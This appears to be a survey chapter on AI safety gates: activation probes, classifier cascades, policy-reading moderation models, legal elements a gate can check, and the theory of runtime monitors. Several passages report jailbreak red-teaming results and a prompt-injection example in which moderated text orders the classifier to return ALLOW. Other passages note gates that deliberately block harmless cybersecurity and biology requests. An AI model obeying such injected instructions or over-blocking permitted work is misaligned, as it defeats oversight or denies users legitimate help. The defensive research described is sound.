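Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, W is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results, and adds b. The total, called the logit, can be any number, and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts it into a probability p between 0 and 1. A logit of −4 gives about 0.02, a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 4 gives about 0.98.

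Used alone, this formula would cause many false alarms. An answer can run to thousands of tokens, and a single odd one with a high logit would be enough to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average logit over the last sixteen tokens:

`average at token t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16`

Suppose fifteen tokens in a harmless chemistry lesson each have a logit of −4, and a sixteenth, the name of a compound, has a logit of 10. Without averaging, the probe would give that token a probability of harm above 0.999. The average over the window is (15 × −4 + 10)/16, or about −3.1, which gives a probability of about 0.04. Five of the sixteen tokens would need logits of 10 to push the probability above 0.5. Harmful instructions tend to run longer than five tokens, so averaging should miss few of them.

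In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which shifts slightly with each new logit and makes older logits count for less over time. This has a similar effect but requires storing only one number per conversation instead of the last sixteen logits.

The new method also changes how much each token counts in the training penalty. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless paragraph before one turns to weapons. Because each label covers a whole exchange, ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 on the shared opening, though nothing in it is harmful. The new method weights each token by e raised to its average logit. A token with an average of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with an average of −3, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If it confidently flags a harmless exchange, the penalty is heavy. In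 tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best.

The probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the best probe missed about 1.4% of the successful ones, nearly matching the much larger Haiku 4.5 classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

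Only a company that runs the model and can read its activations can add a probe, so a business that rents a model from someone else can't. A probe is also closer to the generating model than other gates are, though the model doesn't help compute the verdict. An attacker's words still influence the activations, even though the probe doesn't read the text itself.

Anthropic's final system uses a probe as the first stage and a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 as the second. For escalated exchanges, the gate combines both logits:

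`final logit = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier`

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, which is below a threshold of 0, so the gate would release the answer. Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they make different mistakes. Scores from the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than scores from two ordinary classifiers did.

### What the attackers managed

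Cunningham and colleagues paid people to red-team each system, which meant looking for universal jailbreaks. The attackers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. For each question, language models listed the details a harmful answer would contain and checked the attackers' results against that list. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least half as many details as the unguarded model's answer. An attack that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions was classed as a serious failure.

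| System | Serious failures | Attack queries | Failures per million queries | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

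Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. One attack on the exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme got all eight answers from either cascade, and attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final one.

These counts are small. At the old system's failure rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four serious failures, so finding two could be luck. The three newer systems together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with 8 failures in 993,000 queries where the old rate predicts about 19. The evidence that the final system is safer than the plain cascade is weak, since one more failure would have put its rate above the cascade's. The team also changed the questions and rewards along the way, so the systems were not all tested under the same conditions.

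According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade without the probe, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. This weakens the result for that cascade. When a bounty programme finds nothing, the outcome reflects what its participants could do in the time they had, and better-equipped attackers may do more.

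The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the new team's own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The probe system refuses about a third less than that version and slightly more than the plain cascade. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic and includes any real attacks that the gate caught, so the share of harmless requests refused must be lower. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

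The reduction in computation is much clearer, with the final system needing about a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. If the old design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the new one would add less than 1%.

### Similar designs in current models

OpenAI now uses similar components. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers", which monitor the activations of its two larger GPT-5.6 models as they generate text. If the classifiers predict harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check runs, then either resumes or blocks the answer. A false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer.

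OpenAI also scans all conversations in two tiers. The first tier checks only whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's first stage screens for attacks. The second tier is a model that reasons about OpenAI's list of threats to decide whether to block.

On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI doesn't give the false alarm rate for that set, so these figures are hard to judge.

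The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' real-time verdicts. OpenAI worked to block each reported attack before launch, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

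OpenAI kept this design for its next flagship. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company has to train and tune the activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's searches found some new jailbreaks that it then had to address.

SecureBio, an outside group, tested Astra's biology safeguards as a whole. The safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the larger GPT-5.6 model, Sol. The share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%. The test also counted the model's evasive answers as refusals, so neither change can be attributed entirely to the gate.

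Anthropic's current models come in pairs that differ mainly in their gates. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the classifiers still deliberately block some harmless cybersecurity work.

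Anthropic can also retrain a classifier against one attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. That figure covers a single technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others.

Changing the policy itself takes longer. Fable 5 launched with a gate that blocked almost all questions about biology, including many about symptoms and lab results, and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the gate. Staff rewrote the constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. They then had to check that it still caught harmful requests. The work took several weeks,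 and in Anthropic's tests it cut biology requests going to the less capable model by about 85%.

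## Classifiers that read the policy as they judge

A policy-reading classifier reads the written policy and the text to judge, then returns a verdict, often with reasons. To change a rule, the operator edits the policy, and the new wording applies from the next request. This avoids the kind of retraining that Anthropic had to do for Fable 5's biology gate.

Most of these classifiers are language models with extra training for this task. The best known is OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard, which also comes in a smaller version with about 20 billion parameters. OpenAI recommends it for harms that change quickly and for rules with too few examples to train a dedicated classifier. For instance, a forum about one video game could write a policy on posts about cheating without first collecting thousands of them.

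Some policy-reading classifiers return a score instead of written reasoning. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test of Shieldstral, a model from the French company Mistral, on the rules of the social network Bluesky. For each post, the researchers ran the model ten times with the full policy, each time asking about a different type of harm. They counted the post as safe if every score was below 0.5, and otherwise labeled it with the type of harm that scored highest.

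### What a usable policy contains

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with the safety-tools organisation ROOST, recommends that a policy have four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and allowed content, and short examples near the boundary between the two. The instructions should specify the exact form of the answer, because other software has to process it. The guide also advises policy writers to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and send unclear cases to a person.

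A short policy for the satirical flyer might look like this:

```
HEAD OF STATE POLICY (HS)

INSTRUCTIONS
Judge the content against the rules below. Return a verdict
(ALLOW, BLOCK or REVIEW), a rule number and a one-sentence reason.

"Threat" means a statement that someone will or should physically harm a person. "Satire" means humour or exaggeration about how a public figure does their job.

VIOLATES
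HS1 (severe): Threatens the head of state.
HS2 (moderate): Ridicules the head of state, unless the content is satire.

ALLOWED
HS3: Criticises the head of state's decisions or record.
HS4: Uses words such as "kill" figuratively.

PRECEDENCE
HS1 overrides all other rules. HS2 overrides HS3 and HS4.
If it is unclear whether a threat is serious, return REVIEW.

EXAMPLES
"Somebody should shoot the president." BLOCK, HS1
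"The president has a face like a pig." BLOCK, HS2
"The president's tax plan is killing small shops." ALLOW, HS4
```

The flyer's line, "Four more years of this will kill us", threatens nobody, so HS1 doesn't apply. The drawing ridicules the president, but it is satire about how the president governs, so the exception in HS2 covers it and the right verdict is ALLOW. If the operator deletes "unless the content is satire", the same flyer breaks HS2 and the right verdict becomes BLOCK. If the examples had included a permitted cartoon, the operator would have to relabel it too, or the policy would contradict itself. Because gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text, it could judge the drawing only from a written description.

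Severity levels let one policy lead to several responses. The levels in OpenAI's sample spam policy run from harmless messages to phishing, and the top level calls for escalation as well as a verdict of "invalid". The policy also gives each item two labels, one for spam in the text and one for a request to produce spam. For example, the prompt "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is a request for spam but contains none itself.

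A policy can also be too long. OpenAI's early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best, though the model gives reasonable results with about 10,000. For policies with many categories, OpenAI suggests cutting each category to 300 to 600 tokens. Even then, Roblox's 25 categories would take 7,500 to 15,000 tokens, which could be too many for a single prompt.

### How accurate gpt-oss-safeguard is

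The open models grew out of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on labelling tasks and rewarded it for matching the judgments of human experts. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with general ones on an internal test in which each model receives several policies at once:

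| Model | Items with every policy judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| Larger gpt-oss, before policy training | 32.5% |
| Smaller gpt-oss, before policy training | 32.1% |

The scores look low partly because an item counts only if the model's verdict is correct under every policy in the prompt. If there were ten policies and errors on them were independent, a model that applied each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right for about 46.3% of items (0.926^10 ≈ 0.463). OpenAI doesn't give the real number of policies, and errors probably cluster in difficult texts. With ten policies and clustered errors, a score of 46.3% would correspond to an accuracy per policy below 92.6%.

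OpenAI made the open classifiers from the models in the last two rows. Training on policy labelling added 12 to 14 percentage points, while a sixfold increase in size added less than three. On ToxicChat, a public test built from people's messages to a chatbot, the smaller classifier scored slightly higher than the larger one, with an F1 of 79.9% against 79.3%.

OpenAI reports that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than one that reads the policy, and that reasoning about every item takes too much time and computation for a large platform. Developers still build the older, dedicated kind for such reasons. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), for example, presents one that receives no policy when it judges, although the researchers gave their 14-category policy to most of the models they compared it with.

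OpenAI therefore places small, fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner for subjects such as biology and self-harm, as in the cascades described earlier. In some cases it also runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user receives the answer, and intervenes if it finds a violation. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computation.

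### Designs that trade flexibility for speed

Competing designs differ in how much of the policy a customer can rewrite, and DynaGuard lets the customer rewrite all of it. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a refund that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. No standard list of harms includes refunds, but an airline could write a rule against offering them. The researchers collected about 5,000 rules and combined them into 40,000 policies for training. They had GPT-4o label the conversations by checking one rule at a time, because general models do best that way. DynaGuard then learned to check a whole list of rules at once.

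The taxonomy-adaptive model from Roblox also accepts new categories. Nandwana and colleagues trained it on several public datasets and kept each dataset's own categories and definitions, so that the model would learn to apply whichever ones it was given. They also varied the order in which it produced its reasoning, label and category.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) offers less freedom. The model takes the label names as input alongside the text and scores all the labels in one pass, without generating any text. The customer can choose among the supported tasks and labels, but the paper leaves tests of other labels to future work. The model has only 0.3 billion parameters and took 26 milliseconds on short texts, compared with 426 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Its average F1 was 87.7% on prompts and 82.7% on responses, close to the best of the larger models.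 It is still prone to the kind of mistake word lists make, and flagged a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a fixed policy but lets the customer choose how strictly to apply it. It labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial text as unsafe, and loose mode treats it as safe. To find controversial examples, Qwen (2025) trained stricter and looser models by varying the share of safe examples in their training data, then labeled the texts on which they disagreed as controversial. The better mode depends on whose policy defines the right answer. On Aegis, a public test, the largest version scored 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test, it scored 68.8% in strict mode and 81.3% in loose mode. Customers can't use the switch to add a new rule,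 such as a ban on offering refunds.

Other researchers have tried to shorten the reasoning while keeping the full flexibility. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a model to replace most of its written reasoning with ten internal steps, each a list of numbers instead of a word. The model then writes only a short verdict, such as "unsafe, policy 3". LPG averaged 0.75 seconds per item, about eleven times faster than a similar-sized model that reasons in words. Its average accuracy on two tests was 84.5%, compared with 76.7% for the larger DynaGuard, but nearly all of that lead came from a test whose format and rules resembled LPG's training data. On the harder test, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard 71.8%.

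AdaGuard writes out its reasoning only for rules that it predicts will be hard to apply. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ADAGUARD*, compared it with other models on policies that it had not encountered in training. All the models judged prompts, not answers. The times are averages across this test and several others:

| Model and amount of reasoning | F1 on new policies | Seconds per item |
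|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, none | 79.6% | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard-8B, always | 79.4% | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low | 86.7% | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium | 86.6% | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high | 77.7% | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, none | 86.6% | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, hard rules only | 88.2% | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, always | 88.2% | 11.6 |

Selective reasoning gave AdaGuard the full benefit of reasoning in about two-thirds of the time. But Gemma 4 26B, a much larger general-purpose model from Google, scored 88.8% in 3.9 seconds without guardrail training. The test also favours AdaGuard somewhat, because the same automated process produced both the test and AdaGuard's training data.

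More reasoning doesn't reliably improve verdicts. Late in AdaGuard's training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts the model applied it to, and changed about 17% from right to wrong. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for another model that accepts custom policies. Turning on reasoning raised that model's F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for a film.

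### Whether verdicts follow the written policy

A classifier can score well on all these tests without applying the policy closely. Most policies forbid roughly the same things, so a model that relies on a general idea of harm will often be right by coincidence. Researchers check whether a model is applying the policy by changing the policy and keeping the content the same.

Li and colleagues took conversations that broke one rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly switched its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The specially trained DynaGuard-8B did so in 36%. Changing the order of the rules, which shouldn't matter, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three models called almost everything safe. The models evidently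 used the policy, but often failed to base the verdict on the relevant rule. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing model, and Qwen3-4B missed most violations under the full policy, so Qwen3-4B's better result here doesn't make it a better gate.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) reports a similar test of a system that checks the actions of AI agents. The model gives two verdicts, one from a choice between "compliant" and "violation" and one from a separate safety rating. After the researchers edited the rules, the choice was correct both before and after the edit for 21 of the 30 actions whose right verdict had changed. For example, when they cut the time limit for keeping data from 90 days to 30, the model still chose "compliant" for all six actions that now broke the rule. The safety rating changed correctly for all 30 actions, but it also flagged six actions that kept data for 14 days, which the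 rule allowed.

Image classifiers have the same problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests models on pictures that one policy allows and another forbids. For example, a policy that considers context may allow nudity that a family-safe policy forbids. Existing models often used a general "unsafe" category instead of applying the given policy.

A model trained to adapt to different policies may still need examples of the particular policy it applies. When Nandwana and colleagues left out the training examples generated from Roblox's policy, their model's F1 on Roblox's own test fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. Those examples made up about 45% of the training data, so some decline was likely, but scores on most other tests fell far less. A company that writes an unusual policy might therefore still have to generate training data.

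The satire exception in the flyer policy is an example of what these models find hardest. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The simplest contained about 16 independent rules. The next added exceptions and conditional requirements, and the hardest expressed similar rules through invented concepts, so that general knowledge about harm would be little help. An answer counted only if it listed exactly the rules that the conversation broke:

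| Model and method | Plain rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

A gate needs to find only one violation to block an answer. These conversations broke about six rules each, so a gate could block correctly far more often than the table suggests. The exact list of broken rules matters more when different rules lead to different responses. OpenAI has released stronger general models since this test.

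Some of the mistakes would be familiar to a human moderator. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged the chatbot for claims the chatbot had denied or had only attributed to someone else. Models also applied exceptions because a single phrase suggested them, even when the rest of the conversation showed that they didn't fit. A model that makes this mistake might release a real threat against the president because somebody labelled it "satire".

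Having gpt-oss-safeguard check one rule at a time nearly eliminated the drop in performance that exceptions caused. But 29 rules then require 29 runs per conversation, and someone has to work out in advance which exceptions belong with which rule. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 handle exceptions and invented concepts, but made little difference on plain rules.

Training can address the problem more directly. *SingGuard* (2026) edited rules by widening them, adding exemptions or changing their priority, then relabeled the content under the new text. The same content therefore appears in training as safe under one version of the rules and unsafe under another, so a classifier that relies on a fixed idea of harm can't get every label right.

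The text being judged can also contain instructions to the classifier, such as an order in the flyer's small print to return the verdict ALLOW. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make its classifiers output "access granted" against their instructions. The larger classifier resisted in 72.8% of cases and the smaller in 51.2%, and both did worse than the general models they came from. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, which it doesn't recommend for these models, so the rates could differ in classification.

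### Whether the stated reasons can serve as an audit record

A word list leaves a simple record because the matching entry is the reason for the block. Classifiers that read the policy seem to offer a similar record for complicated rules. OpenAI suggests asking the classifier for the rule numbers and a short rationale, and ROOST's free moderation software can log both.

The log records what the model wrote, which may differ from what determined the verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include invented content, even wording that doesn't match the policy in the prompt. In DynaGuard's fast mode, the model writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation can't have influenced it. LPG returns the number of the rule but keeps its reasoning in an unreadable form. The SafePyramid results suggest that the rule numbers themselves will often be incomplete or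 wrong, especially for policies with exceptions.

A log can still show which version of the policy was in force, what text the model received and which rule it cited. An auditor can then delete the cited rule and run the model again, as Li and colleagues did. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule forbids the content, the verdict probably didn't depend on the cited rule. This test takes extra computation, and someone has to decide whether another rule applies.

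*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that even good test results don't establish who is accountable for a decision. A model can't take responsibility for a block, so the paper recommends using such models only to assist people and giving users a way to appeal. A gate that checks every answer in under a second leaves no time for a person to approve each verdict, so human review must come afterwards, when a user objects or an auditor samples the verdicts.

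## Which rules a gate can enforce

A policy-reading classifier given the text of a law would lack most of the evidence needed to apply it, because laws usually concern what a person did, to whom and in what state of mind, while a gate receives only a prompt and an output. The OSA Network, a group that follows the UK's Online Safety Act, points out that the criminal offence under the Act is something a person does with content, such as publishing it, rather than the content itself. Someone therefore has to turn the law into a test on outputs, and the test rarely matches the law exactly.

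### Three laws, element by element

Lawyers divide a legal rule into elements, the separate facts a court must establish before the rule applies. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, for example, it has been an offence since 6 February 2026 to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult without that person's consent. Such an image appears to be a photograph or film of the person, and appears to show them as an adult in an intimate state. The creator must have acted intentionally and without a reasonable belief that the person consented. A creator who can prove a reasonable excuse has a defence.

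In an English defamation case, the claimant must show that a statement referred to them, reached someone else, and caused or was likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. The publisher's defences include proving that the statement is true. UK law on sexual images of children covers realistic generated pictures as well as photographs, and the test for a generated picture is how old the person looks.

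| Law | Element | Can a gate read it from the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate image of an adult | Looks like a photograph or film | Yes |
| | Appears to show an adult in an intimate state | Yes |
| | Shows a particular real person | Only if the gate can identify the face, though the prompt may give a name |
| | The user meant to create it | No, though the prompt usually makes this clear |
| | No consent, and no reasonable belief in consent | No |
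| | No reasonable excuse | No |
| Defamation | Refers to a particular person | Often, but several people may have the same name |
| | Would damage that person's reputation | Usually |
| | Reaches someone else and does serious harm | No, this depends on who reads it |
| | Is untrue | No |
| Sexual image of a child | Is sexual | Yes |
| | The person looks under 18 | Yes, with some errors |
| | The person in an edited photograph is really under 18 | No |

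Several of the elements a gate can detect depend on appearances. Under the 2025 Act, an image counts as showing an adult if that is the predominant impression it gives, even if some physical features suggest someone younger. This test suits a gate because an invented person has no real age to look up. Consent can't be judged by appearance, because a picture made with permission can be identical to one made without it.

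### The substitute rules

Because the gate lacks some of the facts, its operator has to write a substitute rule that uses only what the gate can read. For intimate images, the substitute might be "block every realistic picture of a recognisable person in an intimate state". This rule blocks too much, because it stops a performer who wants publicity pictures of herself. It also misses pictures it should block. If the user describes a neighbour in detail without naming her, the gate can't detect that she is a real person. Banning all realistic nudity would remove the need to identify people, but it would also block a lot of art and medical illustration.

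The details of the offence create smaller mismatches. The Act excludes edits that add nothing intimate, such as brightening a photograph that was already a nude. A gate that checks only the finished picture would block that edit, but one that also checks the uploaded photograph could allow it. The Act also makes it a separate offence to ask someone for such an image, whether or not anyone creates it. A man who asks a friend to make one may therefore have committed an offence even if the gate refuses the friend.

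An operator can sometimes get the missing fact from an outside source. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain online services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. When a victim reports a picture and its hash goes into a database, the entry records the lack of consent, which the picture itself doesn't show. Like other hash lists, the database helps detect copies of existing pictures but not newly generated ones.

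To prevent defamation, the gate might block any serious accusation against a named living person. That rule would have stopped ChatGPT's false claim that Brian Hood went to prison, but it would also stop a true account of a politician's conviction. It would miss a damaging falsehood in mild language, such as a false claim that a married man spent Tuesday night at a particular hotel. The operator could allow accusations that cite a news report, but the report might be wrong, and English law generally does not excuse someone for repeating another person's libel.

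Of the substitute rules a gate can enforce, the one for sexual images of children can come closest to the law, at least when the people shown are invented. An operator who worries about misjudging age might block sexual images of anyone who looks under 25, much as British shops ask alcohol buyers who look under 25 for identification. This rule blocks images of many adults, and it still misses a real 17-year-old who looks 26 in an uploaded photograph. Unlike a shop, the gate usually can't ask that person for identification.

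UK law allows some of this imprecision on platforms that host users' posts. According to Ofcom, a service must take content down when it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that the content is illegal, based on the information reasonably available to it. The service may also remove lawful content if its terms make this clear. A platform can therefore openly adopt a substitute rule of its own that is broader than the law.

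### Rules and standards

Some elements would be hard to test even if the gate knew everything about the user and the person in the picture. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set before people act, from standards, whose content a court sets afterwards. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A speed camera can enforce the limit, but it can enforce the duty only if somebody first chooses a maximum speed.

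"Reasonable excuse" in the 2025 Act is a standard, and no engineer could have given a gate a complete list of reasonable excuses in February 2026. The Act requires the government to review how the defence works in practice and report within two years of the offence taking effect, so lawmakers evidently expected to learn from real cases.

Kaplow separates the level of detail from the distinction between rules and standards, so a rule can be long and complicated and a standard can be two words. The SafePyramid tests showed that models make mistakes with long policies that have many exceptions, but there was a correct answer under those policies. Under a new standard, people may not have agreed on the correct answer yet.

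A gate has to act before a court can rule, so somebody or something must decide what the standard means before each verdict. The engineer does this for a word list, and the people or models that label the training examples do it for a traditional classifier. A policy-reading classifier has to interpret a word like "obscene" each time, perhaps slightly differently for each text. Regulators can do some of this interpretation in advance. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), which helps services judge whether content is illegal, spends 27 pages on threats, abuse and harassment.

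A rule that replaces a standard tends to cover too much or too little, as Kaplow also discusses. If an operator translates "obscene" as "shows genitals", the gate blocks an anatomy textbook and passes a degrading picture of clothed people.

Vagueness and missing evidence are different problems. The question of whether a woman agreed to a picture is often clear, but the picture doesn't show whether she did. "Predominant impression" is vague, but the picture contains everything needed to judge it, so people can label examples and train a classifier on them. "Reasonable excuse" is about the worst case for a gate because it is vague and also depends on facts outside the output.

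### What a gate can enforce by stopping an answer

A gate that has to act before the answer is complete may be unable to enforce a rule, even a clear one about visible facts. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and can respond to a violation only by stopping it. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, where no later event can undo a violation.

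The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees only one run of the program, so the rule must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor can't see the future, and the program might end at any moment. It must therefore never let the run reach a point that breaks the rule, even if later steps would put things right.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after a finite number of steps, so every violation must become definite at some point.

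The rule "Never print a payment card number" passes all three tests. "Give men and women the same career advice" fails the first, because a single answer doesn't show what advice the model would have given someone else. Schneider's example is information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about secret data. This also depends on what the program would have done in other runs.

Suppose a policy lets an answer repeat a false accusation only if the answer also corrects it. The model writes, "Some websites claim that the mayor went to prison. He did not." The answer breaks the policy after the first sentence and complies after the second. A gate that can only stop the answer must either block this compliant answer at the first sentence or let the accusation through with no guarantee that a correction will follow. If the gate then stops the answer for another reason before the correction,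 the user is left with a falsehood.

The operator can rewrite the policy so that the gate can enforce it. Schneider shows that a rule against denying someone a resource forever is not a safety property, but becomes one if it sets a maximum waiting time. Similarly, the policy could require a correction within one sentence, though this would allow an accusation to stand uncorrected for that long. A better version requires the correction to come first, as in "The mayor never went to prison, although some websites claim that he did." The gate then only has to track whether the correction has appeared, and it stops any answer that makes the accusation first.

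A monitor can also enforce a rule stricter than the one its operator wants. Schneider notes that the stricter rule always prevents violations of the original rule but may also stop permitted runs, and in the extreme case it stops every run. The substitute rule about accusations works partly in this way. Schneider also shows that several monitors used together enforce all their rules at once. Adding a second gate can therefore catch more violations, but it can't release a harmless answer that the first gate blocked.

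The theorem assumes that the monitor can recognise the bad thing when it happens. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) makes this assumption explicit for AI agents, models that act through tools such as email and payment systems. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved addresses is also a safety property, but the gate needs a judge model to recognise personal data, so enforcement is only as reliable as the judge.

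### Holding text back

In *Edit Automata* (2003), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones, as well as stop it. Their *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) proved that these extra abilities let a monitor enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The monitor holds back a series of actions while letting the program continue as if they had happened, then releases the series if it turns out to be valid.

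A gate can likewise hold the accusation about the mayor until the next sentence arrives, then release both if the second contains the correction. If it doesn't, the gate can drop the accusation or insert a correction.

Ligatti and colleagues also point out that when every run is finite, such monitors can enforce any rule about single runs that a computer can decide, as long as doing nothing counts as compliance. Chatbot answers have a maximum length, so for rules about single answers, Schneider's limit does not apply to a gate that holds each answer until it is complete. The gate still cannot enforce the rule about equal career advice. It also cannot enforce many rules about whole conversations, because it has already released the earlier answers.

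The method fails for actions that take effect outside the monitor's control. As Ligatti and colleagues explain, a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then block the email. Similarly, a service can delete text from a user's screen, but the user may already have read or copied it.

Ray proves the corresponding result for agents. A monitor that can hold payments can enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can wait for the confirmation. A gate that must immediately allow or refuse each irreversible payment can't enforce this rule. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't let it enforce any more rules. A chatbot that shows each word immediately has the same limitation, and can reliably enforce only safety properties.

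### How much delay buffering adds

Holding text in a buffer delays the user, but the delay can be small. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for a checker that works one sentence at a time. In its tests, the average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, generation alone takes 3.2 seconds, and the formulas give these totals:

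| Method | Whole answer shown after | First words shown after |
|---|---|---|
| Check the complete answer once | 3.24 seconds | 3.24 seconds |
| Pause after each sentence to check it | 3.78 seconds | 0.24 seconds |
| Check each sentence while the model writes the next | 3.24 seconds | 0.24 seconds |

The last method adds very little delay as long as each check finishes before the model writes the next sentence. At 500 tokens a second, the model would write a chunk in 20 milliseconds and the checker would fall behind. The whole answer would then take about 0.60 seconds, compared with 0.36 for a single check at the end.

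The sentence-by-sentence methods save time but give less certainty. They would judge the accusation against the mayor before the model had written the correction, unless the buffer held two sentences. Some answers are also recognisably harmful only when several innocent-looking parts are read together.

Checking unfinished answers can also waste computation, because, as *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) notes, rerunning an ordinary detector after every new piece of text repeats much of the work. The paper's monitor checks each token as it arrives, like Anthropic's output classifier, but it was trained on 29,000 examples with labels for individual tokens.

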